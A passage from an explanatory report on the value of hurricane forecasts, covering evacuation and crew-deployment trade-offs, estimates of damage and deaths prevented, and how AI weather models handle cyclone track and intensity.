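Planning for future forecasts in this way lowered total expected expense by up to 6% at Norfolk and 8% at Galveston, compared with applying the cost–loss rule from scratch every six hours. The savings were largest for actions that needed 24 to 60 hours, because waiting six or 12 hours in that period often brought useful information. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about 25%, but storms struck unprepared targets slightly more often. A port that moves ships might accept that tradeoff more readily than an official responsible for lives.

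In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) used a similar storm model to study evacuation orders. If officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be unnecessary, and in some places more than 90% will be. Deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 would save major population centres an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs. These savings depend on the cost of each evacuation, which Whitehead found can be far from the usual estimate.

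These two models predict a storm's movement only from the tracks of past storms, so they probably understate what people can learn from real forecasts. Regnier (2020) instead used the NHC's own forecasts from 2014 to 2018, and found that in some regions, officials who have to decide 48 to 72 hours ahead would lower their false alarm rate by more than 10% for every six hours they could cut from that lead time.

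Gaining nine hours of forecast lead time has much the same effect as shortening an evacuation by nine hours. Based on Regnier's figures, this gain could reduce false alarms by roughly 15% in those regions if the official forecast incorporated all of it. A county could get the same benefit by widening its evacuation routes or helping people without cars leave sooner.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

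The best-known estimate of the benefit of extra warning is that 24 hours' notice of a hazard cuts damage by 30%. The United Nations' *Fast Facts* (2025) applies it to hazardous events in general. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems* credits it to a 2019 report by the Global Commission on Adaptation, but that report synthesized other people's work.

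PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?* traced the claim through a 2012 World Bank study to a 1970 graph about floods on one American river. It advises against using the statistic.

The original work is Day's *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation* (1970), a computer simulation of floods in the Susquehanna River basin in New York, Pennsylvania and Maryland. It covers only homes in towns and leaves out businesses, farms and deaths. Without any warning, floods would cause an average of $3m of damage to these homes each year. Residents could prevent at most a third of it by moving their belongings or temporarily flood-proofing their houses. With 6 to 12 hours to act, they could save at least two-thirds of that third, or about 22% of the total damage, after subtracting the cost of the precautions. The main results assume that every resident responds.

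Hydrologists later used Day's work as a general curve linking warning time to damage. The popular claim comes from the 24-hour value in this table.

| Warning time | Reduction in flood damage | Gain per extra hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 10% | 2.5 points |
| 12 h | 22% | 1.5 points |
| 24 h | 30% | 0.7 points |

Day's curve flattens because residents move the easiest and most valuable things first and cannot move the house itself. Warning beyond 24 hours can prevent only about three more percentage points of damage, out of the third that Day considered preventable. If the curve applied to hurricanes, a fourth day of warning would save almost no additional property.

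Other flood estimates differ, especially for short warnings. The World Bank's *Weather and climate services in Europe and Central Asia, a regional review* cites United Nations figures that put the reduction in flood losses at up to 35% with advance warning, and at 10% with as little as one hour's notice in the United States. On Day's curve, a 10% reduction takes four hours' warning.

Estimates of avoided damage depend heavily on whether they assume that everyone responds. A British formula in *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* multiplies the damage that people could avoid by four proportions: those who receive the warning in time, are available to act, are able to act, and act effectively. If each proportion is 80%, the actual saving is 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the potential saving, so a potential 30% reduction in damage becomes about 12%.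 Extra lead time can raise some of these proportions, for example by allowing warnings to reach people who would otherwise be at work. But *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* argues that residents also need to know which precautions work.

Hurricanes differ from river floods in ways that could raise or lower the figure. Carrying furniture upstairs doesn't protect a roof from a 100 kt wind, but a ship that leaves port in time may escape all damage. Each action therefore needs its own curve of avoided damage against warning time. The curve for moving a fleet may still be rising at 48 hours, when the one for household belongings is nearly flat.

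### When to send for power crews

Before a major storm, electric utilities ask other utilities for repair crews, who may travel long distances and cannot easily change destination after they leave. A utility that asks early gets more crews but has to decide where to send them using a less accurate forecast. If it waits, other utilities may already have taken the crews.

Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast Lead Time and the Timing of Crew Deployment*, measured this trade-off with archived forecasts from two AI weather models, GraphCast and FourCastNet. They trained a second model on 2022 and 2023 data to predict which of 2,491 US counties would have serious power outages, and tested it on storms of all kinds in 2024. They assumed that crews went to the 10% of counties with the highest predicted risk, and calculated what share of outages, adjusted for county size, fell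 in those counties during the worst 10% of six-hour periods.

| Forecast lead time | All outages in counties with crews | New outages in counties with crews |
|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 35.6% | 50.6% |
| 48 h | 32.7% | 46.5% |
| 72 h | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| 120 h | 23.8% | 34.7% |

An outage counts as new if the county's power cuts had begun within the previous 24 hours. For all outages, perfect foresight would have scored 89%, and ranking counties by their past outages would have scored about 19%.

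The forecasts' highest relative economic value (REV) fell by only 20% as lead time increased from one day to five, from 0.377 to 0.302. The share of all outages in counties with crews fell by a third over the same range, and about two-thirds of that drop came after the third day. REV covers ordinary periods as well as the worst storms, and its peak applies to a user with a cost–loss ratio of only about 0.02. A utility deciding where to send hundreds of crews before a major storm should therefore give more weight to the decline in outage coverage.

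The loss over the first three days also looks small partly because some of the outages had begun before the utility would have made its decision, and these are a poor test of the forecast. When only new outages are counted, the share in counties with crews fell by about three or four percentage points with each extra day of lead time throughout. If a better model made the 72-hour forecast as good as today's 48-hour one, that share would rise from 43.1% to 46.5%.

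The number of crews a utility gets can matter more than a gain of that size. Golkar and colleagues found that a utility does better by requesting crews three days ahead unless it expects to get more than about 83% of the crews it wants by asking one day ahead. The 95% range for that threshold is 63% to 100%, so utilities would need their own records of past requests to use it. Asking three days ahead instead of five was worth about $22m over the test year's worst periods under the study's central assumptions, and from $4m to $217m under others.

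The study also shows that better predictions do not always improve decisions. Adding information about soil, snow and trees to the weather forecasts raised the skill of one-day outage predictions by 17.5%, but the share of outages in counties with crews did not change significantly at any lead time. Crews go only to the counties at the top of the list, so ranking the others more accurately does not change where crews go.

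Tropical cyclones dominated only 14 of the 71 periods in the comparison, and ten of those came from Hurricane Helene. For Helene the decline was much steeper. Counties with crews had 47.5% of the outages when the utility committed three days ahead, but 18.7% when it committed five days ahead. The counties chosen at three days followed the storm's path through the southern Appalachians, while those chosen at five days were scattered and missed most of the worst damage. A model with more accurate cyclone track forecasts might narrow that gap, but in the Atlantic in 2025 even GDMI was no more accurate than the official forecast at five days.

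## Estimates of the losses and deaths that better forecasts prevent

Nobody can observe the damage that a good forecast prevented, so researchers estimate it from places or periods that had similar storms but worse forecasts. The most detailed estimate covers the United States. The February 2026 revision of Molina and Rudik's *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024) estimates that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2bn per hurricane on average. *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* lists the paper among its forthcoming articles.

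### Counties with the same wind but different forecasts

Molina and Rudik studied all 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. For each storm, they took the 1,000 simulated versions behind the NHC's wind speed probabilities and used a wind model to calculate the wind speed in every county under each version. They used the average of the 1,000 results as the county's forecast and the standard deviation as the forecast's uncertainty. They then averaged the forecasts made one, two and three days before landfall and compared that average with the wind speed that the same model calculated from the storm's actual track and strength.

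Molina and Rudik used 95,263 pairs of a county and a hurricane to compare damage in counties that had similar weather but different forecasts. For example, a hurricane might bring winds of 40 metres per second (m/s), or 78 kt, to two counties in the same state, after forecasts of 40 m/s for one and 30 m/s for the other. If the second county suffers more damage than its usual vulnerability would explain, people there probably prepared less. To isolate the effect of the forecast, they adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for anything that affected a whole state during a given storm. They also sorted the actual wind and rainfall into 20 bands each, so that they compared counties with similar weather.

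This reasoning holds only if forecasts change what people do, and federal spending records suggest that they do. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays for protective work such as evacuations, temporary levees and emergency generators. Counties with forecast winds above 30 m/s received $36m more of this funding than counties with forecast winds below 5 m/s, while those with forecast winds of 20 to 25 m/s received only $4m more than the same baseline. About 18% of the money went to counties where the wind stayed below 20 m/s, a rough indication of how much protection proved unnecessary.

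FEMA's records don't show when the work was done, so some of the money counted as protective spending may have paid for search and rescue after the storm. In their supplemental appendix, Molina and Rudik adjusted for the actual wind and rain, which should account for such spending, and the results hardly changed.

When the forecast underestimated the wind by 4 to 6 m/s (8 to 12 kt), damage in the county was $47m higher than with an accurate forecast, and federal spending on recovery was $9m higher. For an underestimate of 8 to 10 m/s, the increases were more than $220m and $20m. Errors that large occurred in only about 1.7% of the observations.

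Forecasts that overestimated a storm's strength were associated with slightly less damage, presumably because people prepared for the stronger storm. This does not justify exaggerating forecasts, because the damage figures leave out what people spent on unnecessary protection, and repeated exaggeration could make people less willing to act on the next warning.

### How to value a small improvement

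No database records the full cost to households and businesses of boarding up windows, buying supplies and driving inland. Molina and Rudik's method does not require measuring it. They assume that people choose the level of protection that minimises the expected total cost of protection and damage. At that level, the last dollar spent on protection prevents one dollar of expected damage. A slight change in protection therefore leaves the total almost unchanged, so the value of a slightly better forecast can be measured from expected damage alone.

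The rest of the calculation depends on how damage rises with the square of the forecast error. If the forecast has no bias and its errors have a standard deviation of σ, the average squared error is σ². If each unit of squared error adds β to the damage, errors add βσ² on average. The saving from a small reduction in σ is then

marginal value = 2 × σ × β

Molina and Rudik prove that this formula holds more generally, as long as errors follow a bell curve. In counties with hurricane-force wind, they estimate that β is $5.49m, counting both damage and recovery spending. The average σ in their data is 1.4 m/s, so the marginal value is

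2 × 1.4 × 5.49 ≈ $15.4m per county per hurricane, for each 1 m/s taken off σ

In counties with weaker winds, they found no measurable value.

The average σ of 1.4 m/s includes counties hundreds of miles from the storm, where forecasters could be confident of light winds. Among counties within 400 km of the forecast track, the average σ is 4.3 m/s, and the appendix gives an estimated marginal value of $44m. This larger value is a better guide for places that a hurricane threatens.

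### From the formula to $2 billion

Molina and Rudik estimated the value of forecast improvements since 2007, when NOAA set up the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project after the disastrous seasons of 2004 and 2005. Errors in the official wind forecasts had been falling by about 0.4% a year before the project, and fell by about 3% a year afterwards. For each of the 26 later hurricanes, Molina and Rudik calculated how uncertain the forecast would have been if the slower trend had continued, and how much the extra uncertainty would have cost.

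The 19% is therefore the value of the faster progress since 2007. The value of having hurricane forecasts at all would be much larger. Some of the faster progress would probably have come anyway from better satellites, computers and foreign models, so the 19% doesn't measure what the project achieved. The project's research and operations cost about $250m from 2009 to 2019, so it would have paid for itself even if it had produced only an eighth of the saving from one average hurricane.

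The average error in wind forecasts also fell unevenly. A graph in NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* (2024) shows it dropping steeply to about 10 miles an hour by 2013, then varying between 9 and 13, so the 3% annual rate is a poor basis for predicting future savings.

Molina and Rudik have revised the estimate several times. Their 2022 version found a 5% reduction since 2009, worth hundreds of millions of dollars per hurricane. In May 2023 they raised the reduction to 18% since 2007, and in December 2023 to 19%, or $5bn per hurricane.

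According to the NBER summary, the $5bn figure covered only hurricanes that reached Category 3 or caused at least $20bn in damage, which was 18 of the 29 hurricanes from 2005 to 2020. The current version also includes the smaller ones, which lower the average saving. The percentage can stay the same because the average cost falls too. The cost per hurricane without the improvements is about $26bn if $5bn is 19% of it, and about $10.5bn if $2bn is 19% of it. The sample may not explain the whole change, since the estimated value of an improvement in a single county also fell by about half, from $30m to $16m.

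Molina and Rudik's current figures are 19% and $2bn, which appear in both the full February 2026 paper and its NBER abstract page. The NBER summary still gives $5bn.

### Doubts about the estimate

Storms that are hard to forecast may also be more destructive for other reasons. For example, a hurricane that strengthens rapidly near the coast is likely to be stronger than forecast and may also bring a larger storm surge. Comparing counties within the same state and storm removes much of this problem, because a storm that is unusually destructive everywhere affects all the counties being compared.

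Surge is harder to rule out as an explanation because the data do not record it, and the counties with the largest underestimates may also have had the most seawater. To test for this, Molina and Rudik allowed the effects of wind and rain to differ between coastal and inland counties and between the two sides of the track. Their estimate of β fell from about $5.2m to $4.5m, so surge does not seem to explain most of the result. (These figures come from the appendix, which uses slightly different estimates from the main paper.) But the test cannot fully account for surge, because classifying a county as coastal does not show whether its surge was two metres or eight.

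The damage records are another weakness. They come from SHELDUS, a database of losses by county and month. In the paper, hurricanes that struck in the same month have identical totals, which suggests that each storm was assigned the whole month's damage. Gustav and Ike, both from September 2008, are each listed at $21.26bn, and three other pairs also match. Counting each pair's damage once would cut the $377bn total by about $40bn. The duplication could also attribute damage to a storm in counties it barely touched, with an unpredictable effect on β.

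The data also seem to omit other losses. They put Hurricane Ian's damage at $16bn, whereas NOAA put it at about $113bn. If damage from many storms is understated in this way, the true dollar saving could be well above $2bn.

The formula's treatment of private spending assumes that people prepare optimally. If they prepare too little, perhaps because insurance or federal aid will cover their losses, an extra dollar of protection prevents more than a dollar of damage. A better forecast that prompted them to do more would then be worth more than the formula implies. If people already prepare too much, the formula overstates the value of such a forecast. The appendix offers some evidence on how spending responds to forecasts. For the same forecast wind, counties with less uncertain forecasts received more protective spending.

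Finally, the 95,263 observations come from only 31 storms, and all the measured value comes from counties that had hurricane-force wind. The standard error of β is $1.73m, which gives a 95% range of about $2.1m to $8.9m. If the total saving changes in proportion to β, it ranges from roughly $0.8bn to $3.2bn per hurricane, or 7% to 31% of costs, before allowing for any other source of error.

The result doesn't depend on any single storm. When Molina and Rudik left out one hurricane at a time, most estimates stayed close to the original. The estimate was lowest without Katrina and highest without Michael. The assumption that errors follow a bell curve matters more. Real errors include more extreme values than a bell curve allows, so in the appendix Molina and Rudik repeated the analysis after reshaping the errors to fit one. β rose to $25.9m when they reshaped all the errors together, but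 was $7.5m when they reshaped them separately for each hurricane. The second estimate has a standard error of $5.6m, which makes it too uncertain to rule out zero. Molina and Rudik regard both estimates as support for a positive value, but the difference between them leaves its size very uncertain.

Counties with underestimated winds suffered more damage in nearly every version of the analysis. The 19% estimate of the total saving is less certain because it also depends on the shape of the errors and on a guess about how much forecasts would have improved without the faster progress.

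### Landfall errors since 1955

Martinez (2020), in *Forecast Accuracy Matters for Hurricane Damage*, used one observation for each hurricane that struck the United States from 1955 to 2015. He began with many possible causes of damage, including central pressure, storm surge, rainfall, income and housing density, and used machine-learning methods to select the most important. Damage was higher when the official forecast had put the landfall in the wrong place. He estimated that forecast improvements since 1970 had prevented about $82bn of damage in total.

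Martinez's model includes storm surge, which Molina and Rudik's data lack, and covers a much longer period. But it uses fewer than 100 storms and only the track error 12 hours ahead, which is too late for most large protective actions. The 12-hour error may partly stand in for errors in earlier forecasts.

The appendix to *Forecast Accuracy Matters for Hurricane Damage* shows that the estimated link between track error and damage is sensitive to unusual storms and to the choice of model. In one of the main models, a 10% larger track error is associated with almost 5% more damage, but this fell to less than 3% after Martinez allowed for a handful of unusual storms. The effect was significant at the 10% level in five of the eight models that his selection method produced.

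In an earlier version of the study, *How quickly can we adapt to change*, Martinez (2017) similarly found that a 67% improvement in forecasts over 60 years had left damage 16–63% lower than it would otherwise have been. Accounting for unusual storms narrowed the range to 16–24%.

The two studies disagree about track errors. In Molina and Rudik's appendix, an error in a county's forecast distance from the storm's path is not clearly related to damage, and a better track forecast has a measurable value only in some versions of the analysis. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies define the forecasts. A storm that comes ashore 50 nautical miles from its forecast position brings unexpected wind to some counties, and Molina and Rudik count this as a wind error. Their track result makes their dollar figures hard to apply to AI models whose main advantage is in track, but it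 does not mean that track forecasts are worthless.

### What households would pay and what oil producers could save

Economists can also ask people what a better forecast is worth to them. For *Valuing Improved Hurricane Forecasts*, Lazo and Waldman (2011) asked residents to choose between hypothetical forecasts that differed in accuracy and in annual cost to the household. The choices show how much more people would pay for an improvement such as a smaller track error. According to Molina and Rudik, this study and two similar ones show that households in areas at risk value recent improvements at about $300m a year.

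Their own estimate is more than ten times higher. An average of $2bn for each of 26 hurricanes comes to $52bn, or about $3.5bn a year from 2008 to 2022. One reason for the gap is that insurers, employers and taxpayers bear much of the cost of the damage, and households have little reason to pay for savings that go to someone else. Respondents may also not know how a smaller forecast error would help them, and they do not have to pay what they offer. But a survey can capture benefits that damage records miss, such as less worry or an avoided evacuation. Adding the two figures would count some benefits twice, because a household's offer includes the damage it expects to avoid.

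In *The Value of Hurricane Forecasts to Oil and Gas Producers in the Gulf of Mexico*, Considine, Jablonowski and colleagues (2004) applied a cost–loss model to the decision to evacuate offshore rigs and platforms. This method doesn't rely on hypothetical payments, but it requires assumptions about how companies behave. Producers lose drilling time and production if they evacuate needlessly, and put crews at risk if they stay too long. The study estimated that 48-hour forecasts were worth about $8m a year to producers in the 1990s, and that making those forecasts 50% more accurate would add more than $15m a year.

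Like other cost–loss estimates, these figures are potential savings for producers who follow the model's decision rule. They are also based on 1990s prices, production and drilling activity.

### Deaths prevented in the United States

The best-known US estimate of deaths prevented comes from Willoughby, Rappaport and Marks (2007), who concluded in *Hurricane Forecasting* that modern forecasting prevents 66–90% of the hurricane deaths that would occur with 1950s methods. They found it difficult to show any effect on property damage, but later work by Martinez and by Molina and Rudik did find one.

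An estimate that better forecasts prevent 66% to 90% of hurricane deaths leaves a wide range for the number of lives saved. If 30 people die in a hurricane, preventing 66% of deaths means that about 88 would have died with the old methods, while preventing 90% means that 300 would have. Better forecasts would therefore have saved between 58 and 270 lives. The estimate also depends on separating the effect of forecasts from that of other changes since the 1950s, including changes in roads, television, medical care and building standards.

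Recent forecast improvements seem to have had a much smaller effect on deaths. In a separate analysis of deaths alone, Molina and Rudik value each death at $9.39m, a standard US government figure. They find that each unit of squared forecast error adds about $0.16m to the cost of deaths, compared with $4.43m for property, and the figure for deaths is not statistically different from zero. This is consistent with the findings of Willoughby and his co-authors. Once people receive a few days' warning of every hurricane, most of the lives that forecasts can save may already be safe, and a slightly more accurate wind speed forecast adds little. A small effect is also hard to detect because deaths are rare and concentrated in a few storms. Both estimates leave out people who die months or years later from a storm's effects.

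### Forecasts and shelters in Bangladesh

The largest fall in cyclone deaths has been in Bangladesh. *Reduced Death Rates from Cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque et al., 2012) compares the 1970 cyclone, which killed about 500,000 people, with Cyclone Sidr in 2007, which killed 4,234. It attributes the decline to early warnings, shelters, evacuation plans, embankments, tree planting and greater public awareness, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

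Some of the difference comes from the storms themselves. *Why Relatively Fewer People Died?* (Paul, 2009) attributes the low death toll from Sidr to forecasts and evacuation, but also to where the cyclone came ashore and to the mangrove forest that weakened its surge. A fair comparison would need two storms with the same surge, tide and number of people in their path.

*The Deadliest Tropical Cyclone in History?* (Frank and Husain, 1971) reports that most people in the area knew the 1970 storm was coming, but very few took refuge in stronger buildings. This suggests that a lack of warning was not the only problem. In 1991, another cyclone killed about 140,000 people. *Risk Factors for Mortality in the Bangladesh Cyclone of 1991* (Bern, Sniezek and colleagues, 1993) reports a survey covering 1,123 people in the affected area. About 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building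 died, while everyone who reached one survived. People near such buildings may have been safer for other reasons, such as living on higher ground, but a difference that large is strong evidence that shelters save lives.

Forecasts and shelters depend on each other to save lives, so the credit cannot be divided between them. Suppose 100,000 people live in the path of a storm surge, the shelters hold 60,000, and there is no other escape. Of those outside a shelter, 22% die.

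| Deaths | No shelters | Shelters for 60,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| No warning in time | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Warning in time | 22,000 | 8,800 |

Together, the warning and the shelters save 13,200 lives. If either were missing, all of those people would die, so a study of warnings and a study of shelters could each report 13,200 lives saved. Adding the two results would count every life twice. In this example, a more accurate forecast would save no more lives, because the shelters are already full. It could save lives where shelters have room but people reach them too late, or where false alarms have taught people to stay at home.

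### Total, average and marginal value

The estimates for the United States differ in what they measure and in the alternative they compare forecasts with. Total value is everything a forecast saves compared with some alternative. Average value is a total divided by the number of storms, counties or years, and marginal value is what the next small improvement would add.

| Estimate | Compared with | Kind of value |
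|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rudik: $2bn per hurricane | Slower progress after 2007 | Average per hurricane |
| Molina and Rudik: $15.4m per m/s in each county | A slightly less certain wind forecast | Marginal |
| Martinez: $82bn | No forecast improvement since 1970 | Total over several decades |
| Lazo and Waldman and similar studies: $300m a year | No recent improvements | Total for households at risk |
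| Considine and colleagues: $8m a year | No 48-hour forecast | Total for one industry |
| Considine and colleagues: over $15m a year | 48-hour forecasts of the 1990s | Gain from a large improvement |
| Willoughby and co-authors: 66–90% of deaths | Forecasting methods of the 1950s | Share of deaths prevented |

Using one kind of value in place of another can produce large errors. In Molina and Rudik's formula, a county with an uncertainty of 1.4 m/s gains at a rate of $15.4m per m/s from the first small improvement. It would be tempting to multiply this by 1.4 and conclude that a perfect forecast would save $21.5m. But the rate falls as the forecast improves, and at 0.7 m/s it is only $7.7m. If β stays constant, the total saving from a perfect forecast is

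5.49 × 1.4² ≈ $10.8m

or half the first answer.

The oil and gas estimates show the opposite pattern, in which a 50% improvement would be worth almost twice as much as the entire existing forecast. An operator either evacuates a platform or doesn't, so a forecast has little value until it is reliable enough for the operator to keep working when a storm is nearby. Beyond that point, each improvement can prevent many needless evacuations. Molina and Rudik instead assume that people can adjust their protection gradually, which makes the first improvements the most valuable.

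The average saving of $2bn per hurricane is therefore a poor guide to the value of the next improvement. Savings also vary widely between storms, because nearly all the measured benefit comes from counties with hurricane-force wind. A better wind forecast may save almost nothing if a hurricane weakens before it reaches a populated coast, but could save far more than the average if a Category 4 storm is heading for a large city.

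## Which forecast errors do the most harm

So far, AI models have improved accuracy mostly by reducing average track error. That average can keep falling while forecasts for the worst disasters stay as poor as before, because the harm an error does depends on much more than its size in miles.

### Small misses and rare large ones

In the Northern Hemisphere a cyclone's winds turn anticlockwise. When a hurricane moves north onto a south-facing coast, the wind east of its centre blows onshore and raises the water level, while the wind to the west blows out to sea and lowers it.

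Suppose forecasters expect a storm's centre to come ashore 15 n mi west of a city, which would flood the city. If the storm lands 30 n mi east of the forecast point, the wind pushes water away from the city. If it lands 30 n mi west of that point, the track error is the same size, but the city still gets onshore wind, probably weaker than forecast.

Hurricane Milton made landfall just south of Tampa Bay, Florida, in October 2024, and its offshore wind drained water from the bay. Alet and colleagues report that, in a retrospective test, a WeatherNext Cyclones forecast started about three days before landfall predicted the location correctly and with high confidence. But GDMI's average three-day Atlantic track error in 2025 was 66.5 nautical miles, more than enough for a forecast to be wrong about which side of the storm will hit a city.

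A model's mean error can also fall while its worst errors grow. Suppose a new model cuts the error from 50 to 40 n mi in 98 of 100 forecasts but doubles it from 200 to 400 n mi in the other two. The mean error falls from 53 to 47 n mi. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports a similar weakness in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, which predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall in 2020–24 but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

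A good track forecast does not guarantee a good intensity forecast. In 2025 the NHC forecast Hurricane Humberto's track with small errors but made large intensity errors as the storm strengthened. Its intensity forecasts for Imelda were excellent, even though its track errors were large.

### Rapid intensification

Rapid intensification is a rise of at least 30 kt in a storm's maximum wind within 24 hours. The force of wind on a wall grows with the square of the wind speed, so when a storm strengthens from 70 to 100 kt overnight, that force roughly doubles. If this happens on the last day before landfall, a county that needs 48 hours to evacuate has already decided whether to do so based on a forecast of a weaker storm. Hurricane Erick intensified rapidly before it struck southern Mexico in June 2025, and the NHC underestimated how much it would strengthen.

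Cangialosi and colleagues count 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, only slightly above the ten-year average. But the NHC issued fewer forecasts than usual, and these episodes made up about 10% of the total. They were the main reason the NHC's 48-hour intensity error was 13.7 kt, against a goal of 10 kt. The official forecasts also tended to be too weak at the longest range, by an average of 8.8 kt at 120 hours, compared with an average bias of only 1.2 kt at 48 hours.

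Progress on these cases would hardly show in an average. If one forecast in ten involves rapid intensification and has an error of 20 kt, halving that error lowers the overall mean by 1 kt. Forecasters therefore also use the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If 100 episodes occur, a forecaster who predicts 46 of them and raises 54 false alarms has a CSI of 0.30. A forecaster who predicts 67 and raises 33 false alarms has a CSI of 0.50.

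For storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–25, official forecasts had a higher detection rate and CSI than the models available in real time, in both the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. In the Atlantic, their wind errors in these cases were also lower at nearly every lead time. In the eastern North Pacific, some consensus aids and regional hurricane models had lower wind errors than the official forecasts beyond 36 hours, though the samples were small. This comparison is weak evidence about GDMI because forecasters had it for only part of one of the three seasons.

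Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext Cyclones on rapid intensification during the first 24 hours of a forecast. Users of the ensemble must choose how many members have to show rapid intensification before they raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more episodes but produces more false alarms. The model's critical success index reached 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models.

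This comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the developers could choose the best of many thresholds after the event, while a single forecast gives only one result. But the model's probabilities were generally reliable, so users can set their own thresholds. A correct alarm in this test gives at most a day's notice, which is enough to put up shutters but too late for most evacuation orders.

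### Why AI models make storms too weak

Training that improves an AI model's track forecasts can also make the storms it predicts weaker. Developers usually train a model to forecast six hours ahead, then fine-tune it on longer forecasts made of many six-hour steps, to reduce its average error over up to three days. The exact position of a cyclone's small core is hard to predict that far ahead, so a blurred, weaker storm often has a lower average error than a sharp one in slightly the wrong place.

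Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*. They trained three versions of a model closely based on AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, and tested them on cyclones from 2022 to 2024. The version fine-tuned on longer forecasts predicted tracks accurately but made storms far too weak. The version fine-tuned on single steps kept most of the track accuracy and predicted central pressure more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based model beyond 36 hours.

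For Cyclone Mocha in 2023, the model version with longer training forecast a central pressure of 971 hPa four days ahead, while the single-step version forecast 946 hPa. The observed pressure was 944 hPa; lower pressure means a stronger storm. But the single-step version did worse on general weather scores, so a developer choosing between the two on those scores would have picked the version that forecast weaker storms.

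The correction that ECMWF announced in August 2026 leaves AIFS unchanged and adds a second system, trained to predict the errors in its intensity forecasts (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-TC*). One part of this system uses decision trees to estimate the correction from 112 quantities taken from the AIFS forecast and the storm's observed state. The other part uses neural networks whose inputs also include the forecast wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. The final correction is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the trees and 40% on the networks. The training data covered storms from 2016 to 2024, and cases of rapid intensification counted double. Claude Fable 5, an AI model working as a coding agent, designed and built the system in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

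The table gives mean wind errors in knots for 2025, averaged over lead times from 12 hours to seven days.

| Storms | AIFS | AIFS-TC | WeatherNext Cyclones | NHC official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide (70 storms) | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| Atlantic and eastern North Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification in those two basins | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

AIFS-TC's errors are not significantly different from those of WeatherNext Cyclones or the NHC in any row. Its error for rapid intensification is 20.9 kt, with a 95% range of 14.8 to 29.3 kt, though ECMWF's own summary gives about 23 kt. The comparison slightly favours the two AI systems, because their forecasts arrive too late for the NHC cycle they are compared with. Allen and colleagues found little change when they retrained AIFS-TC to allow for a 12-hour delay.

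During rapid intensification, nearly all the error came from underestimating intensity. The official forecasts were too low by 19.7 kt on average, AIFS-TC by 19.5 kt and WeatherNext Cyclones by 23.0 kt, so averaging the three would remove little of the error.

Part of this shortfall comes from selecting the cases after the event. Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of strengthening by 40 kt and a 70% chance of strengthening by 10 kt. The average outcome is a rise of 19 kt. Even if those odds are exactly right, a forecast of 19 kt will be 21 kt too low whenever the storm intensifies rapidly. A port manager would learn more from the 30% chance of a 40 kt rise than from the 19 kt forecast.

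*TCBench* (2026), a standard set of tests for cyclone models, supports both ways of fixing forecasts that make storms too weak. Models trained specifically for cyclones, such as WeatherNext Cyclones, clearly beat general AI weather models. A well-designed correction also made Pangu-Weather's poor intensity forecasts at least as good as those of much more sophisticated models.

### AI ensembles on strong cyclones

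*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 53 storms from 2025, it compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (ENS) with GenCast and FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model that uses the same method as WeatherNext Cyclones. For the other 125 storms, from 2021 to 2023, it tested versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on the ERA5 weather record.

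Chalumeau and colleagues turned each ensemble's positions into a probability map and measured how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. They did not score the mean track, because it can hide distinct possibilities. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the ENS tracks split into several clusters, which no single average could represent.

FGN beat ENS on about 90% of the 2025 storms, and GenCast beat it on 78%. In 2021–23, GenCast beat ENS on 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%. These scores use only ensemble members that produced a track for the storm, and Chalumeau and colleagues left out 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 because too few members produced one. These exclusions could hide some of the worst misses, but they probably don't explain FGN's lead, since 79% of its members produced a track, compared with 66% for ENS.

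FGN and GenCast also located the strongest winds better than ENS but made them too weak, whereas ENS winds were within 10% of ECMWF's analyses on average. These winds come from the models' ordinary weather maps. WeatherNext Cyclones instead takes a storm's maximum wind from separate cyclone maps, which it was trained on storm records to produce, so its intensity forecasts won't necessarily be too weak.

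The results also depend on which models are compared. Chalumeau and colleagues note that in *TCBench*, the US physics-based ensemble had better probabilistic track scores than the AI ensembles tested.

### Deaths from rain, surge and wind

A hurricane's category depends only on its wind, but water causes most direct deaths, meaning deaths from the forces of the storm itself. *New data from the past ten years*, by Brennan, Brown and Pope, gives the causes of direct deaths in the United States.

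| Cause of direct deaths | 1963–2012 | 2013–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |

The figures exclude Hurricane Maria's deaths in Puerto Rico, which had no definitive recorded cause. Nearly as many people died indirectly as directly in 2013–22, for example from traffic accidents or carbon monoxide poisoning. About 5% of the indirect deaths were related to evacuation.

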